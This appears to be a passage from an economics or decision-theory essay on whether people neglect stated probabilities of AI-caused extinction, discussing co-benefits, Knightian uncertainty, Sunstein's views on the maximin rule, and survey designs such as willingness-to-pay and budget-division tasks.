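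Asking people for their own estimates after they read the number would show whether the picture changed their beliefs. It did if the estimates in the 0.1% and 10% groups move closer together. If the estimates stay as far apart as before but the two groups no longer differ in how concerned they are, that is probability neglect.

### Rules that also prevent other harms

Someone may support a rule whatever the probability of extinction because the rule has other benefits. For example, independent safety tests might also stop criminals from using AI to design biological weapons or attack power stations. Growiec and Prettner leave misuse and accidents out of their calculations, and say that the total risk from AI is greater than the risk they study.

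If the rule in the threshold example also prevents other harms worth 2 units, its total benefit is

2 + 500p.

This is more than the cost of 1 even when p is zero. A person who sees the rule this way should always say yes, but still pay far more for it at 10% (52 units) than at 0.1% (2.5 units). But if preventing the other harms is worth 200 units, the total benefit is 200.5 units at 0.1% and 250 at 10%, so a hundredfold increase in the probability of extinction raises the rule's value by only about a quarter. A person who takes the probability into account can then seem to ignore it, even when asked how much they would pay.

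Support for a measure that would help only against extinction should still depend on the probability. Such measures are hard to find. A pause in AI development is not one, because people may also want a pause to protect their jobs. A sealed refuge where a few people could outlive a catastrophe comes closer, and a survey could ask about one even if nobody plans to build it.

### When nobody knows the probability

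The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where people can measure a probability, and uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests that AI may be a case of uncertainty. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. If he is right, a stated probability of 0.1% is also a guess, and it may be reasonable to ignore it.

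People can still make decisions without probabilities by following the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein takes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea how likely each outcome is should choose B. The rule doesn't use the probability of being shot, so a person who follows it will give the same answer whatever probability a survey states.

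The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule plausible when three conditions hold:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that are almost impossible to accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Otherwise the rule would demand precautions against Agar and Vilaça's alien battle fleet.

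Extinction clearly meets the maximin rule's condition about unacceptable outcomes. Whether people care little about what they would give up depends on the policy. A modest testing requirement would give up little, but a permanent ban on advanced AI could give up enormous gains in health and wealth. The rule therefore defends support for testing at every probability much better than it defends support for a ban at every probability.

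Sunstein seems to have become less favorable to the rule over time. In *Laws of Fear*, he called it appealing whenever uncertainty is present, and particularly important for extremely bad outcomes. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being, though he allows exceptions, including one for Knightian uncertainty. In a 2024 essay, he says the rule makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and caution is not too burdensome.

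Many economists object that only an infinitely cautious person would follow the rule. Sunstein replies that this assumes people know the probabilities. He accepts that the objection can hold when they know a range, such as a 0.02% to 0.05% chance of a terrible outcome. Other economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein responds that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, but that this doesn't mean they know the odds.

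The rule works badly for people who face many dangers at once. Sunstein imagines a society with 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser but still very bad dangers, some with a 90% chance of happening. If the society spends whatever is needed to prevent the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left to prevent a disaster that is very likely. Applying the rule only to AI could also lead people to neglect other catastrophes whose probabilities are just as uncertain.

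Caution can have a terrible worst case too. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls the strongest demands for precaution "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Growiec and Prettner note that advanced AI might design vaccines that prevent a deadly pandemic, or the pathogen that causes one. Someone who compares only the worst cases could find extinction whether or not advanced AI is built.

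Sunstein thinks that complete ignorance of the probability is rare and that regulators can usually at least give a range, which is sometimes enough to make a decision. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it without knowing where in that range they fall. Similarly, a person who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 1% and 20% can support a rule that is justified at any chance above 0.2% without choosing a number. A person whose range is 0.1% to 10% can't decide this way, because the range includes chances below the threshold, and should want better evidence.

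Uncertainty about AI is no reason to ignore probabilities that rest on good evidence. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid on a known orbit will hit the Earth. People who respond to that number but not to a stated probability of an AI catastrophe may be making a sensible distinction. If they ignore both, uncertainty about AI doesn't explain why they ignore the asteroid figure.

### Which measures could reveal an error

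Researchers cannot detect an error from a yes-or-no question about regulating AI, because people could reasonably give the same answer whether the stated probability is 0.1% or 10%, for any of these reasons. Researchers can detect one from ratings of concern only if they also record each person's own estimate of the probability.

Willingness to pay is a stronger test if the question rules out the other good reasons for ignoring the stated probability. Researchers should ask people to assume that the probability is correct, describe a safeguard that helps only against extinction, and say how much it would lower the risk. The stated probabilities should be no higher than about 10%, where the economic models still predict a large response. Even then, people may not know how to put a price on survival, so a rise of much less than a hundredfold between 0.1% and 10% would be little evidence that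 they ignored the probability, but offering the same amount at both would be hard to justify.

People dividing a fixed budget among several risks do not have to say what survival is worth, so Elga and colleagues could compare their participants' choices with a correct answer. A researcher could repeat their task and show half the participants, chosen at random, a takeover picture beside the AI risk. The picture changes neither the stated probabilities nor how much the money would achieve, so the best division stays the same. If people who see the picture give AI about the same share at every stated probability, while the others give it more as its probability rises, the picture has caused a mistake.
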